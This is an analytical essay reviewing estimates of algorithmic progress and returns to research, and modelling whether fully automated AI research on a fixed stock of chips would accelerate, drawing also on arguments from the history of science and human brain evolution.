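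A second measure is the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They add that a fuller measure would include what models can do beyond predicting text. Several other published figures are also close to threefold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is illusory because some measure the efficiency of training and others the efficiency of running a finished model.

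Broader tests give higher estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, where a model should score about 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Because the sets of models tested on each benchmark overlap, the method can compare models that were never tested on the same one. From this scale the researchers inferred that efficiency grew about sixfold a year, and two alternative calculations gave 10-fold and 20-fold.

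The highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that already exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and puts the efficiency gain at 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But a developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, an advantage the leader lacks. DistilBERT, an early product of this technique, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with only 3 per cent of its training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, without which DistilBERT could not have existed, so rates of this kind are a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

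The DistilBERT example appears in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies. His best guess is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, including gains from later stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. He also calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". For instance, GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the compute, which would extrapolate to a 244 million-fold efficiency gain per year.

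| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to reach GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5× to 64× with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× (2× to 50×) |
| Epoch AI's review | Best guess for all stages of training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
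| MIRI | Least compute to reach a given level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

Ho also criticizes his own 2024 study. It assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which he says is clearly false. He accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate, a correction that Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, proposed.

He also finds the high figures hard to reconcile with the models' designs. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. If efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between them, yet their designs do not look that different.

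### Taking the improvements out again

The 2024 estimate implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual inventions behind this gain.

The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They compared older and newer versions of one component at a time, measuring how much compute the network needed to reach a set prediction error. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the method the network uses to track word order. Most of the newer versions cut the compute needed by less than half.

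They then tested the improvements together, including the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The combined saving was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly duplicate one another. The total rises to about 76-fold with published estimates for three changes they did not test: better data, better ways to split text into units, and networks that use only some of their parts for each word. That is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

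To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared the LSTM with a modern Transformer and with a "retro" Transformer that had four later improvements reversed. The modern and retro Transformers gained from extra compute at almost the same rate, so the newer components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM fell further behind, needing 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach an easy target and 29 times to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, the gap becomes 77-fold.

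A change in how developers divide their compute has a similar effect. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models and less into more text. Two years later, researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction made little difference in the small training runs Kaplan's team had studied, but reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 for runs at 2023 scale.

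For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their reconstruction has three parts:

| Source of the gain | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer, with Kaplan's advice | 352× |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it comes from the two changes whose value depends on the size of the training run. In a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade or so of research might cut the compute needed by a factor of about 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law provides in ten years.

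This kind of gain can keep growing even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that share one up-to-date design but use more compute every year. Their efficiency rises about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM with the same performance, but stays at twice that of a plain Transformer. Algorithmic progress can therefore look exponential or absent, depending on the comparison.

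This weakens the view that hardware and algorithms drive growth separately. If much of the past growth in algorithmic efficiency came from running a few inventions at ever larger scales, it would stop when training runs stopped growing. Past growth would then be a less reliable guide to what automated research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips, though supporters of the feedback argument often use it that way. The inventions might also be harder to recognise, since a method that greatly improves large runs may show little benefit in small ones.

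The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. In an earlier version of the study, which Epoch AI's review discusses, the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. A modest error in the LSTM's slope would change the total substantially, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. Their reconstruction also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained and stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Ho points out that capabilities improved during the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Scale cannot easily explain this improvement, which he thinks probably came from better data.

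### The part that data played

Drawing on his experience in the field, Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit algorithms with whatever progress compute does not explain, when much of it comes from better training data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which have nearly identical designs and training methods. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3 was trained on a larger collection that included much more mathematics, code and quiz questions, much of it machine-written and chosen to build the skills that benchmarks test. Qwen3 does far better on those benchmarks, but Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still win on material nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

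Millidge also cites spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI laboratories. Their work includes examples by doctors and scientists, and replicas of popular websites on which models can practise. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence for his overall claim, and proposes testing it by holding compute fixed, training old and new designs on old and new data, and seeing where the gains come from.

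A year later, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a similar experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models that combined them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy tests, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Upgrading both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold gain expected if the separate gains multiplied. The gains therefore overlap, in roughly the same proportion as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

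This supports Millidge for small models on general tests. Patel and Han expect careful selection of training text to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb text of mixed quality. They also think the main achievement of the newer recipes was making very large training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency at a fixed small scale doesn't capture.

If data accounted for most of the progress, sustained growth depends on where more data would come from. Most of the datasets Patel and Han compared were selected from the same web archive, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so far. Writing examples by hand is expensive. Millidge sees the need for so many of them as a reason to expect general AI later, since a system that learned as people do would not need them. But Patel and Han report a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that choosing data is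 largely trial and error, which automated researchers could do quickly. Neither experiment tested machine-written text, so it is unclear how far such text can extend the supply.

### The same curve from different returns

Growing inputs can offset diminishing returns, so smooth exponential growth is weak evidence about whether returns are diminishing. Power and spending figures show the hardware purchases. The research behind algorithmic gains is harder to count, and the efficiency curve alone is not enough to determine how productive that research was.

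Suppose that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year for a decade. Any of these histories would produce that curve:

| Growth of accumulated research per year | Effect on efficiency of doubling all past research |
|---|---|
| 9× | Rises 1.4-fold |
| 3× | Doubles |
| 1.7× | Quadruples |

Suppose AI systems take over the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and the amount of research they do rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. If accumulated research had been growing ninefold a year, efficiency would from then on gain only a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth would fall. If accumulated research had been growing threefold a year, efficiency would keep growing exponentially. If it had been growing only 1.7-fold, each doubling of efficiency would take less time than the one before.

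## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

Whether automated research would speed up or slow down on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much progress additional research produces. Economists measure this by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, meaning the percentage growth each researcher produces. The density of computer chips has kept doubling about every two years, so its growth rate has hardly changed, and productivity must have fallen by the same factor as the number of researchers has risen. They found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which is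 the eighteen-fold fall in productivity that Thorstad uses against the feedback argument. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the yearly decline as about 6.8 per cent. Bloom and colleagues also found rising effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

The result is less damaging to the feedback argument than it sounds. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so each doubling of researchers went with roughly five doublings of density. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and colleagues treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. Chips had become some 32 million times as dense, and it is hardly surprising that doubling density again takes more people than the first doubling did.

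Research effort has produced much smaller gains across the whole economy than in chips. Economists measure these gains by total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the United States it grew 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew 5.15 per cent a year, so each doubling of effort came with only about a quarter of a doubling in productivity. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but a feedback loop would accelerate if its returns matched those of chip research and fade if they matched those of the whole economy.

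### The condition for acceleration

Charles Jones, one of the study's authors, had proposed an equation for the growth of ideas in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this model, the technology's percentage growth rate is δL^λ A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of discovery by only 41 per cent, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β measures the fishing-out effect. If β is 1, doubling A halves the percentage growth that the same research effort produces.

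If A and L both grow exponentially, the growth rate of A is constant, so L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. The growth rate of A must therefore be λ/β times that of L. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is about 5 for chip density and about a quarter for the US economy.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If C is the computing available to run them and A is how efficiently they use it, research effort is the product of the two, L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

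dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. When λ is 1, this condition means that each doubling of A must take less than twice as much research as the last.

If β is 1 and r is 0.7, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, so growth slows. If β is 1 and r is 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15. Each doubling then takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 7.7 times as long as the first.

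This second case has a flaw, since with β at 1 it needs a λ of 1.2, and people who get in each other's way cannot have a λ above 1. Other pairs of exponents give the same r without this problem, but they change the pace:

| r | λ | β | Each doubling time, compared with the last | Sum of all doubling times, if the first is a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.23× | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.35× | No limit |
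| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.87× | 7.7 years |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.89× | 9.2 years |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.97× | 29 years |

So r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly. If extra researchers add little, either change is gradual.

With a fixed stock of chips, sustained exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, suggests that people might keep it there. Governments could put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as they imposed and lifted lockdowns during COVID.

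If hardware is also growing, exponential growth doesn't require r to be exactly 1. When computing capacity C grows at a steady rate and r is below 1, the growth rate of efficiency A settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of C. With r at 0.7, that is 2.3 times. The world's AI computing capacity has recently doubled about every seven months. If that continued and automated research used a constant share of it, efficiency would eventually double every three months. This would be exponential growth despite diminishing returns, but it would last only as long as the supply of new computing kept growing exponentially. The equation also assumes that thinking is the only input to research.

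### Estimates of r

Measuring r requires a history of both the technology and the research effort behind it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record how much each new version improves its Elo rating. Doubling the computing also raises the rating by about 99 points, so the researchers could convert software improvements into equivalent increases in computing. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

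Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 per cent a year from 2013 to 2024 and the number of tests grew 23 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but this method is reliable only when both quantities have grown exponentially for long enough that their growth rates have settled. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to 255 data points, they got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. With these values, tests growing 23 per cent a year would in the long run support efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year. The loop would therefore slow down, whereas an r of 2.4 implies that it would accelerate.

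For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of improvement. They started with a range for r of about 0.03 to 37, then narrowed it using that rate and the growth in the number of people publishing in the field. The table shows their results and rougher figures from Forethought.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
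| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and degrees | about 4 | Not given |
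| Computing hardware | Research spending | 5 to 7 | Not given |

The ranges for the four fields in the middle cover 90 per cent of the probability. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the evidence for that estimate is weak. Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of progress by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

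Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the research and gives the chess result the most weight because its data are the best. It treats that result as weak evidence against a runaway loop and the results from other fields as hints in favour of one. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but the difference between chess and the other fields may be partly due to method. An average over ten or twenty years cannot show whether progress slowed during that time, and in chess, using detailed data lowered the estimate of r from 2.4 to 0.83.

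There is least evidence for language models, which matter most here. Erdil and colleagues did not estimate r for them. Forethought mentions a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI that put r at least as high as in computer vision, but gives no figure or range. Growth at AI laboratories allows a rough calculation. Efficiency has grown about threefold a year and research labour about 2.3-fold, according to an automatic summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, and simple division then gives an r of about 1.3. According to the same summary, correcting for the computing used in experiments brings r below 1.

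### How these estimates could mislead

Every estimate depends on a stand-in for research effort, and there are often several plausible ones. For chess, one could count the people who work on the best engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so choosing it makes r look lower. Using spending exaggerates the growth in effort, which makes r look too low. When a company doubles its research budget, some of the money goes to higher salaries, and the additional people it hires may be less productive than those it already had.

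Leaving out an input has the opposite effect. If machine-learning researchers made progress partly because they had more computers to experiment on, an estimate that counts only researchers attributes all of that progress to them. The chess estimate partly avoids this problem because it measures effort by the number of experiments, but that may make it a better measure of the returns to testing than of the returns to thinking.

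The data can rarely show which measure of effort is right. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy and found that productivity and research effort had risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. A standard test could not rule out that λ was zero, meaning that research effort had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues do not claim that λ is zero, only that anyone who believes otherwise needs reasons from outside the data. In chess, the link between effort and progress was statistically significant, but causation could run both ways, since developers may run more tests when they expect good results.

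The estimates should also track how much computing AI systems need to run, because that must fall for the systems to supply more research from the same chips. The computer vision estimate is based on the computing needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate on the amount of practice a system needs, so neither quite measures the A in L = CA. Forethought argues that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the computing needed to run a model by a factor of only two to four, which by itself would lower the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to about 1. Reducing the computing a finished model needs, for example by storing its parameters less precisely, might raise the estimate again to between 1 and 2.

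A more basic worry is that Jones's equation may not hold for automated research. It summarises periods in which research effort grew steadily, in some fields by only a few per cent a year. Automation might multiply that effort by hundreds almost at once, and nobody has data on the effect of such a jump.

### From computer vision to automated AI research

Forethought's best guess for AI software is that r was between 1 and 4 in early 2025, falling to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stopped growing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a later paper by Davidson and Houlden, sets out each step from the computer vision estimate to a single figure:

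| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

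The first adjustment is the largest and perhaps the hardest to justify. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a better model instead of a cheaper one, and a better model may be more useful for research than a second copy of the old one. Davidson and Houlden judge that this improvement is worth two doublings in the number of copies. They cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5, and settle on 2. They trust the experiments more, and using 1.7 with everything else unchanged would have made the final figure almost exactly 1.

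The fifth row is just as uncertain. It relies on an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which the efficiency of reaching a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months. Efficiency doubled every nine months in Epoch AI's broader study, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16. But in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, efficiency gains in language models depended heavily on the size of the training run. A correction based on image recognition may therefore be far too large or far too small for language models.

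Davidson and Houlden account for uncertainty by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, and conclude that progress has about a 60 per cent chance of accelerating after full automation. That percentage follows directly from their choice of range, since a range with the same spread centred on 1 would have given 50 per cent. The evidence is consistent with acceleration but does not make it much more likely than not.

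### A large speed-up with r below 1

Even if r is below 1, automation could speed up progress a great deal for a while. The value of r determines how the pace changes from one doubling to the next, but AI researchers would first raise the pace itself. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to millions within a few years. Far fewer people work on the most advanced AI. That much more research effort would produce years' worth of progress at the old rate before diminishing returns used up the advantage.

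Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7, λ is 1, and automation shortens the first doubling of AI software to one month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last: 30 days, then 41, 55, 74 and 100. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. If this pattern continued, the second year would bring only about two doublings, which is roughly the pace they estimate for software before automation.

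### Simulating the whole course

Davidson and Houlden simulate the process with more realistic assumptions. They start from the moment a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies the labour available for research by 900. The company's computing never grows, people never slow the research down, and AI labour increases in proportion to the quality of the software. The model draws four quantities at random from these ranges:

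| Quantity | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research (r), adjusted for experimental compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900-fold because labour has strongly diminishing returns in the model. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of software progress comes from labour and half from computing for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because they also get in each other's way. Together, these changes make progress 15 times as fast. Other researchers put the same scenario to five AI researchers,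 who estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 rather than 15, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements by then.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a 57 per cent chance that software alone would produce at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18 per cent chance that it would produce at least ten. For the same progress within four months, the chances are 41 and 12 per cent. They define a year of progress as what software and hardware together have recently produced in a year. Because they attribute half of that to hardware, three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements at the recent rate.

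When Davidson and Houlden let AI assistance build up gradually over five years, the chance of three years' progress in one year stayed about the same (59 per cent), but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. This version starts with higher returns and more room for improvement because it begins before AI has made the easy gains. They call the whole exercise a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and advise readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers.

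### What the ceiling does

If r stayed above 1, the equations would make software infinitely good, so the model includes a ceiling on how good software can become with a given amount of computing. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, and r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. Progress then slows, even though most of the possible improvement remains.

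Making ten years of progress in one year therefore requires a distant ceiling as well as a high r. Davidson and Houlden think the ceiling must be more than ten orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated laboratory, and that returns must stay favourable for most of the way. They estimate that it is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away, based on how far AI training falls short of human learning and how far human learning falls short of the best possible, and they call this a massive uncertainty. The largest past gain they could find was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

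The steady decline of r is also a guess. Returns might worsen much sooner, for instance if further progress requires huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run. They might also stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, and the acceleration would then last much longer.

### How much the threshold matters

*Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, which set r to 0.7 and kept its author's median values for everything else. It concluded that full automation would still speed up AI research considerably. Davidson and Houlden's model supports this. With every other quantity at its median, their equations give roughly the following results for the first year:

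| Case | Doublings of software in the first year |
|---|---|
| Recent pace, without automation | 4 |
| Automation with r at 0.7 | 14 |
| Automation with the pace fixed at 8 times the old one | 32 |
| Automation with r at 1.2 | 33 |

With r at 0.7, automation produces about three and a half years of software progress in one year. The pace falls throughout and returns to its old level in less than two years. It falls more gently than in Eth and Davidson's example because extra labour adds less in this model, so a slowdown in labour growth also reduces the pace less.

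The bottom two rows are nearly the same because an r of 1.2 produces very little acceleration. The pace rises by less than a third before the approaching ceiling starts to reduce it. In the median case, almost all of the dramatic result comes from the assumed eightfold jump at the start, and little from the self-sustaining process. A much higher r would change this, but an r of 1.2 mainly keeps the initial speed-up from fading during the first year.

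An outside observer would have trouble telling the two kinds of progress apart at first. In the first two months, software would double between four and five times with r at 0.7, and between five and six times with r at 1.2. The total improvement would differ by a factor of little more than two, and published estimates of how much algorithms improve in an ordinary year disagree by more than that. The difference would become clear only as doublings took longer with r at 0.7 and stayed short with r at 1.2, and only if the laboratory's computing had not grown in the meantime.

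## What the histories of science and evolution show about self-improvement

The estimates of r all come from research done by people, so writers on both sides also argue from processes that seem similar to AI self-improvement. Sceptics often cite science, which has improved its own tools for centuries without runaway growth. Their opponents often cite evolution, which turned an ape's brain into a human one within a few million years.

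### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued from science in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The core of Chollet's argument is this:

1. Science improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools for making further discoveries.
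2. Of the systems we can observe, science is possibly the closest to a self-improving AI.
3. Scientific progress has been roughly linear. Physics advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, mathematics moves little faster than it did in 1920, and medicine has improved at a steady pace for decades.
4. Self-improving AI will therefore also make linear progress, or level off.

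The effort put into science has meanwhile grown exponentially. Yudkowsky (2013) suspected in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that in many fields exponentially growing investment produces about the same amount of progress every year. In his later reply to Chollet, he broadly accepts that recent science looks linear, but he blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to hamper a single unified AI. He gives no evidence for this explanation. If science instead slowed because its problems got harder, AI would face the same problems.

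Chollet's own explanation is that training takes longer as knowledge grows, researchers specialise more narrowly, and communication between the parts of any large system slows it down. Yudkowsky answers that these are features of human brains. Every newborn starts from nothing, and people exchange ideas slowly, through speech, whereas an AI system could copy what it knows.

Both men may have conceded too much to the third premise, since physics has no unit for comparing progress in one half-century with progress in another. Progress in chips can be measured by transistor density, which grew exponentially over much of the same period, though the number of researchers also kept growing. Chollet also claims, more broadly, that no complex real-world system keeps growing by a constant factor. Yudkowsky points to world economic output, which has done so for a long time. That refutes the general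 claim, but the economy also gained people and machines every decade, so it's a poor guide to a self-improvement loop running on fixed inputs.

Chollet's history is good evidence that discoveries got harder, but his conclusion about self-improving AI also depends on how much research each improvement in AI would add. Suppose each unit of scientific progress takes twice as much research as the last, and research effort doubles every 15 years. Science then advances linearly, by one unit every 15 years. Now suppose AI systems take over the research, and each unit of progress also increases the amount of research they can do in a given time. If each unit doubles that amount, progress stays linear. If it triples the amount, each unit takes a third less time than the one before. If it raises the amount by only half, each unit takes a third longer. The past record is the same in all three cases,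 so it can't be used to predict which one would occur.

Chollet also argues that no individual human could build a superhuman AI. In his view, civilisation will build it over a long time, and a single AI will be no more able to build its successor than a single person is. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything human players had learned over generations. This disproves the general rule that one system cannot outdo a civilisation. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play and score millions of games inside a computer, and much research has no test that quick and certain.

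### Bigger brains under steady selection

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks most of this difference in ability comes from how the brain works, so he doesn't take it as evidence that modest increases in brain size bring enormous gains. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough.

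His own argument is about the energy brains use. The human brain takes roughly a fifth of the body's energy, which is then unavailable to, say, the immune system. Natural selection should therefore reach a balance where a little extra energy would add about as much to reproductive success in one organ as in another. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking brings little benefit, or extra neurons add little thinking, selection will favour a smaller brain that saves the difference. But hominid brains grew, so improvements in how they worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total.

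Yudkowsky concludes that returns to cognition did not fall steeply over this range. He also argues that successive improvements did not take longer and longer to evolve. In his rough chronology, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. He admits that these markers are arbitrary, but brain size itself grew at a steady or slightly rising rate.

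One problem is that selection for intelligence probably intensified. The more hominids did with their brains, the more their success depended on them, so steady growth could conceal falling returns. Yudkowsky uses population genetics to limit how far this could go. If a mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. For a population of half a million:

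| Advantage of the mutation | Chance of spreading to everyone | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 |

If later improvements to the brain had brought only a tenth of the advantage that earlier ones did, brain evolution would have nearly stopped, because most of those improvements would have disappeared by chance and the rest would have spread ten times more slowly.

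This argument shows only that bigger brains brought enough extra offspring for selection to favour them, and those offspring need not have come from better problem-solving. Yudkowsky suggests that hominids may have competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest. A slight mental advantage could then have brought many extra children, and selection would have kept favouring bigger brains even as they added less and less to problem-solving. The evidence also covers only a fourfold increase in brain size. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepts that returns may have levelled off in recent evolutionary history. At most, the evidence shows large gains without a steep decline in returns over that range, which is less than the many rounds of improvement the feedback argument needs.

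### How much of the gain was culture

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology, and points out that human intelligence has not changed much. Reaching the Moon, for example, required techne as well as intelligence. If techne explains most of what separates humans from chimpanzees, the gap between them is weaker evidence of what a better brain can do.

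Yudkowsky himself develops the objection that language allowed knowledge to build up across generations, and that a species may make that transition only once. He imagines a hundred million people whose success depends on how much knowledge they can pass on. Going from passing on none of their knowledge to 1 per cent might matter far more than going from 1 per cent to 99. If so, AI would not get a second gain of that size, however well its copies shared knowledge.

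In reply, he cites the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than one would expect if speech and writing had already delivered most of the benefit. He also doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold, since people still can't copy a skill from one mind to another or rewrite their own brains. But he concedes that it is hard to confirm or refute a one-time gain from growth records alone.

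The objection rules out the Moon landing as evidence. It does less to weaken the argument from the brain's energy use, which depends on brains having grown, not on what people later built. Even there, culture may be part of the explanation. Returns could have stayed high because there was more to learn from other people, which made a brain that learned well more useful. Today's language models already learn from a large share of what people have written, so they cannot get that gain again.

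### Looking back from a lineage that succeeded

Only an intelligent species can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, any species that asks will find that it did so in their own past, and may think it was easy.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the example of lockpickers who have a few hours to open several locks. In a simple case with two locks, the time needed to open one is equally likely to be anything up to 200 hours, and the time for the other anything up to 20. Few people will open both within two hours, but those who do will have spent an average of 40 minutes on each, so their times give no sign that one lock was ten times harder.

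By the same reasoning, if intelligent life requires several extremely unlikely steps, observers should expect those steps to be spread fairly evenly over their planet's history. On Earth that means gaps of hundreds of millions of years. The path from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took about five million years, which is probably too short to include one. Yudkowsky thinks the origin of life, complex cells or multicellular organisms may have been such steps. He thinks even the fifty million years or so from mouse-like ancestors to humans were probably too short.

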